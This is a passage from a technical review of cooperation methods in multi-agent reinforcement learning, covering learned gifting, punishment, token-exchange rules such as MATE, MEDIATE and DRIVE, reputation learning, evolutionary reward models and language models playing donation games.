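In one Cleanup run, a single agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the environment, but it received the largest gifts. LASE scored 0.80 in Cleanup on the equality measure used for Harvest, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. Independent learners without gifts scored 0.82 because their rewards were all low and almost equal.

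LASE also distinguished between partners. Among three scripted agents in Cleanup, it gave the most to one that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random and the least to one that only tried to collect apples. When one LASE agent played with three ordinary learners, its gifts led one of them to clean while the other three agents gathered apples. The group earned about as much when an agent trained on the group's total reward replaced the LASE agent, but that agent did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. The other two ordinary learners were free riders, since they benefited from the cleaning that LASE's gifts encouraged without giving away any reward themselves. The LASE agent still earned far more than it did in a group where nobody cleaned.

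### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

LIO did poorly in all four of LASE's games, including Cleanup. The gap was even larger when the researchers expanded two of the games to eight agents:

| Method | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity aversion (agents dislike unequal rewards) | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Social influence (agents gain by affecting others' actions) | 3.5 | 207.5 |
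| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Independent learners without gifts | 0.1 | 135.0 |

In snowdrift, LIO earned less than a sixth of what independent learners earned without gifts. This suggests that its gifts encouraged the wrong behaviour or that its settings did not suit the game. The researchers note that LIO needs someone to set the scale of its gifts by hand for each environment. Their version of Cleanup was also harder than the original, since agents saw only part of the map and had to walk to each piece of waste. These results are evidence against LIO as a general method, but they do not overturn its success with two agents.

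In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, a separate group retested LIO with 20 runs per game. LIO again produced high cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In two-agent Coin, it produced less cooperation than a newer method that shapes opponents through actions. In four-agent Coin and twelve-agent Harvest, it did worse than fixed rules for exchanging reward. It also produced less cooperation in most games when the researchers changed the scale of the rewards during training. Learned incentives therefore seem to work in small games with well-chosen gift sizes, but much less reliably in other settings.

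### From gifts to penalties

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to penalties. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would harm it most. If the other agent takes one of these actions, the first agent may impose a penalty that grows with the estimated harm. Punishing also lowers the punisher's own reward. The agent punishes less often if earlier penalties have not reduced defection.

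In a public goods game with five agents, each can put 1 into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its contribution, so it loses 0.4. If all four other agents fine a defector, contributing becomes the better choice once each fine exceeds 0.1. In practice, agents cooperated fully with fines of at least 0.3, even when punishing reduced the punisher's reward by up to 1.4.

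Tang and colleagues also tested their method in four larger games, with five runs each. Several comparison methods had a plain punishment action, and most of them failed to produce cooperation. Removing the network that identifies harmful actions cut the group's environment reward from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin game and from 119.6 to 31.8 in snowdrift. Removing the rule that adjusts how often agents punish changed the environment reward by less than 0.2% in every game, but this measure leaves out the reward agents lose by punishing, which the rule is meant to reduce.

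Identifying the right behaviour was therefore essential, as it was with gifts. But these agents do not learn that punishing is worth the sacrifice either. A formula determines when they punish, and Tang and colleagues choose fines large enough to cancel the gain from defecting.

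## Do fixed rules for exchanging reward work better than free gifts?

Fixed rules have produced more cooperation than gifts in most direct comparisons, although some of those comparisons were biased toward them. Under a fixed rule, the designer decides when reward passes between agents, and the agents learn only how to act in the task. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) proposed Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), the rule that later work builds on. An agent that is doing well sends its neighbors a token of thanks, which is a fixed amount of reward, and each neighbor responds with a positive or negative token. Tokens are peer incentives but not gifts, because no agent chooses to send them.

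### How MATE works

Each agent learns a value function V, an estimate of the return it can expect from its current situation. After every step it compares what happened with what it expected:

$$TD_i(r)=r+\gamma V_i(\text{next})-V_i(\text{now})$$

If the result is zero or more, things have gone at least as well as the agent expected. The exchange then has three steps:

1. An agent whose environment reward passes this test sends a token worth x to every neighbor. In Harvest, its neighbors are the agents it can see; in the smaller games, they are all the other agents.
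2. Each neighbor adds the token to its own reward and runs the test again. It replies with +x if it passes and −x if it fails.
3. Each agent learns from its environment reward plus the largest token and the lowest reply it received.

Because MATE uses the lowest reply, one dissatisfied neighbor is enough to penalize the sender, however many others are content. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's reward, and a negative reply doesn't increase the replier's, so MATE creates and destroys reward instead of transferring it between agents. It resembles budgeted gifting, except that the budget is unlimited and agents can also fine each other.

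*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) compares MATE's replies to tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move. An agent using MATE starts with a reward, penalizes harm immediately and keeps no record of past harm. Because the penalty arrives in the same step as the harmful action, the learner avoids the long delay that makes gifting so hard to learn.

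### How large must the token be?

In the running prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are R = −1 for mutual cooperation, P = −2 for mutual defection, T = 0 for a lone defector and S = −3 for its victim. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* works out what MATE does to each of them:

| Situation of the agent | Reward with tokens | Running game, x = 1 | Payoffs times ten, x = 1 | Payoffs times ten, x = 10 |
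|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R + 2x | 1 | −8 | 10 |
| Lone defector | T − x | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Victim of a lone defector | S + x | −2 | −29 | −20 |
| Both defect | P | −2 | −20 | −20 |

When both agents cooperate, each receives a token and a positive reply. When only one defects, the defector is doing well, so it sends a token. The other agent keeps the token but is still worse off than it expected, so it replies with −x.

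Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when R + 2x ≥ T − x. Against a defector, it is at least as good when S + x ≥ P. Both hold when

$$x \geq \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

In the running game the two terms are 1 and 1/3, so the token must be at least 1. At exactly 1, a cooperator whose partner defects gets −2, the same as under mutual defection, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the token is slightly larger. A token between 1/3 and 1 removes greed but leaves fear, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game much like the stag hunt.

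Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the dilemma, but the token must now be at least 10. If it stays at 1, defecting again gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the partner does. An agent that defects gets −1 instead of −8 if its partner cooperates, and −20 instead of −29 if its partner defects.

These payoffs depend on an assumption about which agents count as doing well. The assumption is correct for two agents that still act at random. With tokens of 1, they average −1 per round, so environment rewards of −1 and 0 pass the test, while −2 and −3 fail. It would break down once the agents' behavior settled, because MATE trains the value function on rewards that include tokens. Two steady cooperators that had come to expect 1 per round would fail the test with an environment reward of −1 and stop sending tokens. Two steady defectors that expected −2 would get exactly that,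 pass the test and start rewarding each other for defecting. The rule should therefore help most early in training, while the agents' behavior is still mixed.

### MATE against gifts

Phan and colleagues compared MATE with zero-sum gifting, gifting from a replenishable budget, and independent learners without gifts, running each method 20 times. The token was always worth 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, MATE agents were among the most cooperative, matching published results for LIO, the learned-incentive method from the previous section. Agents with either form of gifting ended in mutual defection, as did agents without gifts. Their combined reward was −4 per round, worse than the average of −3 for two agents choosing at random.

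In the Coin game, where an agent loses 2 when another agent takes its coin, MATE agents had the highest total reward and the highest share of coins in their own color, with both two and four agents. Agents with gifts did about as well as random agents in groups of two, but worse in groups of four. In a group of four, a coin picked up regardless of color changes the total by 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −0.5 on average, so agents that get better at reaching coins without getting better at avoiding the wrong ones lower the total more than random agents do. In Harvest, as described earlier, MATE made little difference with six agents but avoided the later decline with twelve.

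The prisoner's dilemma result is weaker evidence against gifts than it looks. A replenishable budget grows only with environment reward, and no payoff in this game is above 0, so under Lupu and Precup's original rule the budget would have stayed empty throughout training. The comparison is therefore between zero-sum gifting, in which each gift is deducted from the giver's own reward, and a rule that can add as much as 4 units of new reward per round to a pair of cooperators. The two also differ in whether agents choose to give, whether the reward given depends on behavior, and whether agents can penalize each other. The result does not show which of these differences matters.

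One variant shows that tokens alone are not enough. Its agents compared each reward with their average so far in the episode instead of with their value function, and they learned to defect. Phan and colleagues consider this measure too short-sighted. Another problem is that the average includes tokens, so a single exchange raises it above what steady cooperators earn from the task, and they send no more tokens for the rest of the episode.

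### Letting the agents set the token

A designer who does not know the payoffs cannot calculate the right token. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai criticize MATE for relying on hand-tuned token values that do not adapt when the environment changes. Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, tried tokens from 0 to 8 in the Coin game. A token of 1 worked with two, four and six agents but failed when they scaled the rewards down. The range of tokens that worked also narrowed as the group grew.

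Tokens could be too large as well as too small, which the condition above does not predict because it sets only a minimum. Phan and colleagues had warned that an agent with a very large token could "bribe" the others. This can happen because, in the second step of the exchange, a victim adds the token to its reward before it decides on its reply. Suppose that a victim in the running game is used to −1 per round and the token is 2. The token raises the victim's reward from −3 to −1, so it passes the test and replies with +2. The defector ends with 2 instead of −2. Mutual cooperation still gives 3, but its advantage over defection shrinks from 5 to 1.

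MEDIATE, Altmann and colleagues' extension of MATE, starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every ten episodes:

$$x_i \leftarrow \max\left\{x_i+0.1\cdot\frac{\text{change in average value estimate}}{\text{previous average value estimate}}\cdot|r_{\min}|,\ 0\right\}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ is the lowest environment reward the agent has received so far. If the agent's value estimate rises from 10 to 12 and $r_{\min}$ is −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04.

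The agents also need to agree on a token value. When two agents used tokens of 1 and 2, they cooperated less than when both used 1 or both used 2. MEDIATE therefore averages the tokens without revealing any of them. Each agent splits its token into parts, keeps one and sends the others to its neighbors. Each agent then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the total of these sums divided by the number of agents is the average. In the synchronized version, each agent starts its next adjustment from this average. In the isolated version, it uses the average in exchanges but keeps adjusting its own token separately.

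Altmann and colleagues averaged the following results over eight runs. The first two columns give the share of coins that agents took in their own color.

| Method | Coin, two agents, scaled-down rewards | Coin, six agents | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronized | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| Automatic tokens without averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
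| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| Budgeted gifting | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1232 |
| Zero-sum gifting | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1230 |
| Independent learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

An agent that ignores color takes its own coin half the time with two agents and a sixth of the time with six. Agents with gifts stayed close to these rates, so they had learned almost nothing about whose coin was whose. With six agents, automatic tokens worked hardly better than gifts until the agents averaged the tokens.

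The order reversed in Harvest, where both forms of gifting scored above MATE, although neither was clearly better than no exchange. This looks more like Phan and colleagues' six-agent result than their twelve-agent one, so MATE's advantage in Harvest depends on the setting.

MEDIATE's formula has a flaw too, because it can't adjust the token when the lowest reward is 0. Adding 3 to every payoff in the running example gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. The dilemma is unchanged and the token still needs to be 1, but every adjustment is now 0, so the token stays at 0.1.

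### The same comparison with quantum circuits

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* repeated the comparison of gifts and tokens with Q-learning agents built on simulated quantum circuits. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, MATE agents cooperated with each other in more than 87% of rounds and MEDIATE agents in 73% to 83%. Agents with zero-sum gifts defected, and those with a gift budget cooperated only for brief periods.

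MEDIATE's tokens settled at about 0.7, below the minimum of 1 needed to make cooperation dominant, but tokens of that size can still make cooperation easy to reach. They turn the game into a coordination game in which two cooperators each get 0.4, a lone defector gets −0.7 while its partner gets −2.3, and two defectors each get −2. With these payoffs, an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates at least 21% of the time.

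The study also tested the game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents. MATE and MEDIATE agents mostly cooperated with each other. With zero-sum gifts, one agent ended up exploiting the other almost all the time.

The study used the same learning algorithm for gifts and tokens, so the result is useful evidence that MATE's lead does not depend on policy gradients. It provides little evidence about larger problems, because the games had two players and two ordinary actions, and there were 15 runs per method. The study also includes Harvest, but only to compare quantum circuits with an ordinary neural network, without gifts or tokens, and the circuits performed worse than random play for much of training. The result is also not independent confirmation, because Claudia Linnhoff-Popien of LMU Munich is an author of this study and of the papers that introduced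 MATE, MEDIATE and DRIVE.

### DRIVE: exchanging differences instead of tokens

DRIVE, the method in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, needs no token. An agent that passes the same test as in MATE tells its neighbors the reward u it has just received. Each neighbor j replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current stretch of training and that number:

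$$\Delta=\bar u_j-u$$

The sender adds to its reward the lowest difference it gets back, and a neighbor subtracts from its own the lowest difference it has sent. When both agents cooperate or both defect, their rewards are equal, so the difference is zero and neither reward changes.

Suppose that A keeps defecting while B keeps cooperating. A reports 0, and B, whose average is −3, replies with −3. A ends with 0 − 3 = −3 and B with −3 + 3 = 0. They have swapped payoffs:

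| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **A defects** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now dominant, with a margin of 2 in both cases. In general, the two margins are R − S and T − P, which are positive in every prisoner's dilemma. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies the margins by ten, and adding a constant to all payoffs does not change the margins.

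The full swap takes time to develop because B replies with its average reward. A's own reward cancels out of the sum, so A ends up with B's average. If the two have cooperated for a long time and A defects once, B's average is still about −1, so A gets about −1, the same as if it had cooperated. A loses reward only if it keeps exploiting B. The paper defends using an average because replies based on single rewards would set off large transfers after one lucky or unlucky step.

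The calculation is similar for an agent that has been defecting alongside its partner and tries cooperating once. Its average is about P, so it ends with S + T − P. That is better than P only if T + S > 2P, which is also the condition under which a defector gains by transferring enough reward to make another defector cooperate. The running game satisfies this condition, with −1 against −2. A prisoner's dilemma with a lower S may not, so the claim that cooperation is dominant holds for lasting behavior but not for every step.

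More awkwardly, the rule treats skill the same way as exploitation. If one agent earns 3 by harmless work and its neighbor earns 1, the first agent reports its reward and receives a difference of −2 in return. It ends with 1 and the neighbor with 3. It would still end with 1 if it earned more, so it has no reason to work harder. The rule suits agents with similar abilities that measure reward on the same scale.

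### How DRIVE performed when rewards changed

The DRIVE experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. With stable rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. They tied for the highest rate of own coins collected in two-agent Coin, DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coin, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest.

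The researchers then changed the scale of everyone's rewards during training in four ways:

- a steady rise to five times the original size;
- a decay to less than 2% of it;
- a jump to ten times the original size, followed by further steps upward;
- a wave that repeatedly brought the rewards close to zero and shrank over time.

DRIVE agents cooperated about as well as before under the first three reward changes. Under the wave, their cooperation dipped whenever the rewards almost vanished and then recovered. MATE agents, still using a token of 1, maintained their cooperation only in Harvest under the steady rise. In every other combination they cooperated much less, sometimes less than independent learners that exchanged nothing. The token condition predicts this loss when rewards grow, because with rewards ten times as large, a token of 1 is a tenth of what the prisoner's dilemma requires.

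These tests show that a fixed token is fragile, but they are a weak test of DRIVE. They leave out both forms of gifting and MEDIATE, which also adjusts to the scale of rewards. They also change every agent's rewards in the same way. If only one agent's rewards had grown tenfold, its neighbors would have compared rewards on different scales.

### What happens when agents don't play along

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that broke the rules. The agent either ignored the exchange altogether, sent no tokens, or sent tokens but disregarded the replies. In Coin with four agents, each kind of rule-breaking lowered the group's total reward, though it stayed above that of independent learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, one rule-breaker made no visible difference.

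The obvious way for an agent to avoid fines is to disregard replies. In the running game with a token of 1, it then gets 0 from mutual cooperation, because it keeps the token but not the reply, and 0 from exploiting its partner. It therefore no longer has an incentive to cooperate.

The researchers also made messages fail at random. Each exchange had four steps that could fail: sending a token, receiving it, sending the reply and receiving the reply. If each step fails 40% of the time, only about 13% of exchanges between two agents succeed. At that rate, MATE agents in Harvest still cooperated about as well as they did without failures. Their performance dropped sharply at 80%, while in Coin with four agents it was already falling at 10%.

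DRIVE is more exposed to dishonesty because its agents exchange numbers instead of fixed-size tokens. A lone defector that doesn't report its reward keeps its reward of 0. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* argues that staying silent brings no stable advantage because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But a sender gains from a reply only when it earns less than its neighbors' average, so a successful defector, which earns more, has no such gain to give up.

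False replies are worse. Suppose two agents cooperate and earn −1 each, but B claims an average of −5. The difference it reports is −4, so the lie leaves A with −5 and B with 3. In a large group, the sender adds the lowest reply, so one exaggerated reply overrides any number of honest ones. The paper acknowledges false replies as a weakness but analyzes them only theoretically. It also shows that, because the sender takes the lowest reply, a defector that reports its reward incurs a penalty if at least one neighbor it harms answers truthfully.

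Under MATE, a neighbor that always answers −x gains nothing for itself and can lower the sender's reward by at most 2x, the difference between an honest +x and a false −x. The harm is limited because the token has a fixed size, which also makes MATE sensitive to the scale of rewards.

### Who decides to share?

MATE and DRIVE agents have no action for sending a token, reporting a reward or replying. The training program does these things for them, and the agents learn to cooperate in a game whose payoffs the designer has altered. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes this as ordinary reward design, meant to make cooperation worthwhile immediately instead of waiting for agents to discover its distant benefits. The rules have a practical advantage over a central controller that redistributes reward, because each agent needs only its own experience and messages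 from its neighbors. Unlike LIO, they also don't need a model of how the other agents learn.

If sending were voluntary in MATE but replies remained automatic and honest, a lone defector would expect a negative reply and send nothing. In the running game with a token of 1, it would get 0 instead of −1, and its victim would get −3 instead of −2. Two cooperators would still send, because each gains 1 from the reply, and they would still get 1 each. Making sending voluntary would therefore bring back fear, the incentive to defect against a defector, but not greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator. The result is a coordination game, in which cooperating is worthwhile if the partner cooperates at least half the time.

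If the exchange were voluntary, DRIVE would lose its benefit. Cooperators gain nothing from exchanging equal rewards, and a lone defector that does not take part in the exchange gets 0 instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating, so the original prisoner's dilemma returns. An experiment could test whether learning agents would keep sending tokens under a voluntary version of MATE by making the token an action, as Lupu and Precup did with the gift.

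## Do agents keep giving when they can tell who gave before?

The agents in Lupu and Precup's Harvest all looked alike, so none could return a gift to the agent that had given it. Lupu and Precup explain what was missing with an idea from biology, reciprocal altruism. Trivers used the term for behavior in which an organism lowers its own fitness to raise another's and expects the other to return the favor later. Stephens added that it requires very many chances to give and a way to identify cheaters, which accept help without returning it.

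Lupu and Precup consider the first condition easy to meet because training lasts for many steps. The relevant count, though, is the number of chances within one episode, and Harvest's 1,000 steps probably provide enough. The second condition is harder to meet. Lupu and Precup could have given each agent an identifier, but each agent would then have had to learn a separate gifting policy for every other agent, which becomes impractical in large groups.

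### When repaying a gift is worthwhile

Even if agents meet both conditions, giving may not increase their reward. The donation game shows what else they need. One agent, the donor, can either give up c of its own reward to provide another agent with a larger benefit b, or do nothing. If two agents can donate to each other in the same round, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets b − c if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, it gets −c and the other gets b.

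Suppose that two agents take turns as donor, and each gives for as long as the other has always given. Let δ be the discount factor from one turn to the next. A donor that gives now pays c, receives b on the next turn, pays c again on the one after, and so on. Its discounted total is

$$\frac{-c+\delta b}{1-\delta^2}$$

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and nothing later. Giving is therefore at least as good when

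$$\delta \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

With c = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. At δ = 0.9, an agent that keeps giving can expect a total of about 0.79, so it should give. At δ = 0.5, the total is about −0.07, so it should refuse.

In a zero-sum gift, b equals c, so the threshold is 1. No agent that discounts the future at all will give such gifts, however well it remembers its partners, because two agents that repay each other only pass the same reward back and forth. Identifiers alone would therefore not have sustained zero-sum gifting in Harvest. The gifts would also have had to induce behavior that creates extra reward, such as restraint in picking apples. Two agents that recognize each other could gain by exchanging budgeted gifts, but the gain would come from the outside subsidy, and the agents might not conserve any more apples.

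### From repaying givers to reputation

In direct reciprocity, an agent gives to those that have given to it, which works only if the same two agents meet again. In indirect reciprocity, an agent gives to those that have given to others, so it can reward a stranger if it knows the stranger's reputation.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) analyzes a donation game in which no pair meets twice and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, later partners can't respond to it, so the only equilibrium is for every donor to refuse. If everyone sees it, or if recipients tell everyone, agents can sustain giving when δ ≥ c/b, the same threshold as for two agents that take turns. If agents know which round is last, they can't sustain giving even when every action is public.

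Even when agents can see who gave before, everyone refusing to give is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody else responds to it. Information about past giving therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it the likely result of learning, as with joint hunting in the stag hunt.

Agents can keep giving even if they don't always know who gave before. Under a rule called image scoring, an agent's score rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and others give to it only if its score is high enough. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports that this rule withstands agents that never give if qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, b is what the recipient gains, and c is what the donor gives up. With c = 0.3 and b = 0.5, donors must know the score more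 than 60% of the time, but in Harvest they never knew it.

Under image scoring, agents that give to everyone earn as much as those that check scores, as long as nobody refuses, so they can become common. Agents that never give can then exploit them. Under more robust rules, an agent keeps its good reputation if it refuses a recipient with a bad one. Theorists have identified eight such rules, known as the leading eight. In the standard model, as described in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), donors also sometimes fail to give by mistake, so a rule that never forgave would punish agents that had meant to cooperate.

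### Learning to judge and to act

In most work on reputation in reinforcement learning, a designer writes the rule for judging others. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed COOPER, a method that learns this rule together with the policy that uses it. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, normally starting at 0, and nothing tells it whether a high score is good. At every step, it does three things:

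1. It combines its scores with those of its neighbors in a social network.
2. It chooses an action based on the scores and its observation.
3. It updates its partner's score based on their last two encounters.

Neural networks handle all three. The probability of each action depends on the scores, so the training algorithm can calculate which changes to the scores would have made a rewarding action more likely and adjust the judging networks to match. Unusually, training uses the score an agent computed after an encounter, which already reflects the action taken, rather than the earlier score the agent acted on. Song and colleagues argue that this bases learning on the latest information, but it also means that the policy being trained is not quite the one that chose the actions.

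The first experiments placed a single COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine gave only to agents whose score exceeded 0.5, and they raised or lowered a partner's score by 0.25 after each encounter. On their own, agents with these rules end up refusing to give. The COOPER agent learned to give until its score passed the threshold, and the others then gave to it. When it was well connected in the network, its good opinion of the others spread, and they began giving to each other as well.

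A learner can thus discover that a good reputation brings more reward when its partners already respond to reputation. But training in these tests also pulled the learner's scores toward the average of its neighbors' scores, so it did not learn from environment reward alone.

Song and colleagues switched off this pull when they trained groups of only COOPER agents. The table shows the share of decisions in which agents cooperated, with c = 0.3 and b = 0.5, in a network where a few agents have many links and most have few.

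| Group | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, scores start at 0 | 72.6% |
| 10 agents, scores start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, scores start at random | 48% |
| 10 agents, scores start at 1 | 38% |
| 10 agents that can pass on false scores | 47% |
| 30 agents, scores start at 0 | 39.8% |
| 60 agents, scores start at 0 | 33.6% |

Cooperation can therefore arise without partners that already reward it. Ordinary policy-gradient learners ended up refusing to cooperate even in an easier game with c = 0.1. But COOPER's success depends heavily on the starting scores and on honest gossip, and it shrinks in larger groups. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip spreads too slowly in these groups, since two agents are on average about 1.6 links apart in a group of 10 and about 3 in a group of 60. The larger groups also trained for fewer episodes, because their episodes were longer and the total number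 of training steps was the same, and this may explain part of the decline.

Each pair met about five times per episode, so agents could have cooperated through direct reciprocity as well as reputation. They were patient enough for direct reciprocity, since a discount factor of 0.99 per step comes to about 0.90 between one meeting of a pair and the next, well above the threshold of 0.6. Cooperation fell markedly when Song and colleagues removed gossip. It never emerged when they removed the network that learns from encounters, but this also left agents with no useful information to share through gossip, because scores no longer depended on what anyone had done.

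The Coin game was harder for COOPER. Ten agents played it in pairs on a 5 × 5 grid, and cooperating meant leaving the partner's coins alone. COOPER agents cooperated moderately more than the comparison agents. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents need more information about past behavior.

### A rule that does not repay givers

In a group of ten agents, all linked to one another, every agent learned much the same rule, and it looks little like reciprocity. In Song and colleagues' simplified version, an agent gives if its score for its partner is above −0.3 and refuses if the score is below −0.6. It lowers the score by 1 after giving and raises it by 1 after refusing. Two agents that follow this rule both give in one encounter and both refuse in the next, so each earns 0.2 and then 0, an average of 0.1.

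Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium. They argue that an agent that refuses when it should give gets 0.5, then gets −0.3 when it has to give and its partner refuses, so its total is still 0.2. This calculation covers only an agent that refuses once and then returns to the rule. Under the simplified rule, an agent's score for its partner depends only on the agent's own actions, so it gives in every second encounter whatever its partner does. A partner that never gave would therefore get 0.5 every other time and average 0.25, two and a half times what it gets by following the rule, so the rule is not an equilibrium.

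This summary simplifies the trained networks, whose decisions also depend on gossip and on the agent's own reputation. But the agents with few links in the first network, where cooperation was highest, behaved in a similarly odd way. They gave only some of the time after an encounter in which both sides had given, and always gave otherwise. So they gave to partners that had just refused them, whereas the leading eight rules generally refuse such partners.

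It is puzzling that the other learners did not exploit this. They may not have trained long enough to discover how, or gossip may have protected the givers in ways that the summary leaves out. Song and colleagues could test whether exploitation is possible by freezing a trained group and training a newcomer to maximize its own reward against that group. If the newcomer learned never to give, the group's cooperation would not be stable. Their tests with false gossip do not answer this question, because lying about others is different from refusing to give.

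### Rewarders in an evolving population

Biologists and game theorists have long studied a related question without learning agents, which is whether individuals that give up some of their own payoff to reward others can survive in a population. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, model a prisoner's dilemma with four fixed strategies. Defectors defect, and plain cooperators only cooperate. Punishers and rewarders cooperate and also give up some of their own payoff, punishers to lower the payoff of defectors and rewarders to raise the payoff of anyone who cooperates with them.

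Let y be the share of defectors, and let ε be what it costs to reward or punish one partner. The average payoffs Π of rewarders and punishers compare with that of plain cooperators as follows:

$$\Pi_{\text{rewarder}}=\Pi_{\text{cooperator}}-\varepsilon(1-y)$$

$$\Pi_{\text{punisher}}=\Pi_{\text{cooperator}}-\varepsilon y$$

Rewarders earn less than plain cooperators whenever anyone cooperates, because plain cooperators receive the same rewards but give none. This gap widens as cooperation spreads, while the gap between punishers and plain cooperators narrows. With ε = 0.6 and 10% defectors, rewarders earn 0.54 less per game than plain cooperators, and punishers earn only 0.06 less.

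Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 individuals on a grid, where each played against its four neighbors and tended to copy those that did better. With ε = 0.6, cooperation nearly disappeared when a reward or penalty changed the recipient's payoff by 0.4 or 1. More cooperation survived when the change was 3, five times the cost, especially if an outside institution also paid the punishers. Defectors persisted in every case. Punishment raised cooperation more than reward did, but reward produced a higher total payoff, because a reward can give the recipient more than the giver loses, while a penalty lowers both payoffs.

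This population model shows which strategies spread when individuals copy more successful ones. Part of the result also applies to learning, because the same equations describe a learner that uses the Hedge rule from the stag hunt analysis. If such a learner chose among these four strategies, rewarding would again earn a lower payoff than plain cooperation.

However, every rewarder in the model starts with the rule of rewarding cooperators. It does not have to discover that rule or work out that a reward it gave earlier made someone cooperate later, and ordinary learners fail at both steps. The four strategies also have no memory of past partners. Rewarders that recognized each other and rewarded nobody else would escape the disadvantage, provided that receiving a reward added more to an agent's payoff than giving one took away, but Nguyen and colleagues leave reputation-based strategies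 to future work.

### Language models as donors

Researchers have tested language models in donation games since at least 2024. They mostly prompt the models with a description of the game and an instruction to maximize their own payoff, rather than training them on the game's reward like the agents above. Whatever the models have learned about reciprocity comes from earlier training, largely on human writing.

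In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, 12 agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A recipient got twice what the donor gave up, and no two agents met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The half of the agents with the most units at the end survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The group could improve over ten such generations, although no model's weights changed.

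Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more over the generations, on average across five runs, while Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little and GPT-4o gave less. Claude still failed in two of its runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful ones, so Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of early generosity. When donors could see only the recipient's own last gift, Claude's improvement was weaker and Gemini's disappeared. Information about whom the recipient had dealt with therefore seems to matter, as the theory of justified refusal predicts.

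Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and added gossip. After each round, the recipient posted a public comment on the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows the share of decisions in which agents gave when the game had no known end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
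| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The first four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, follow the theory closely. They refused to give when nobody else could learn what they had done, and mostly refused even with gossip when they knew which round was last. Some of the chat models gave in that case too, although it did not serve their interests. The runs were short, though. Judging by the reputation scores, each agent made only four decisions about giving. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a signal of 0 or 1 and did not say which meant good, cooperation fell sharply. So prompted models rely on a shared meaning that COOPER agents have to build up during training.

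Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report weaker results for reputation in *CoopEval*. They paired six language models in every combination and had them play four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the partner gains 2. All six defected in single rounds. They cooperated somewhat when they played the same partner repeatedly, but far less when partners varied, even though they could see each new partner's record. Zhu and colleagues' agents also met new partners each time, but they saw verbal judgments as well as a record of actions, which may explain part of the difference. The most effective arrangements in *CoopEval* were contracts that made payments depend on actions and mediators that acted on the players' behalf.

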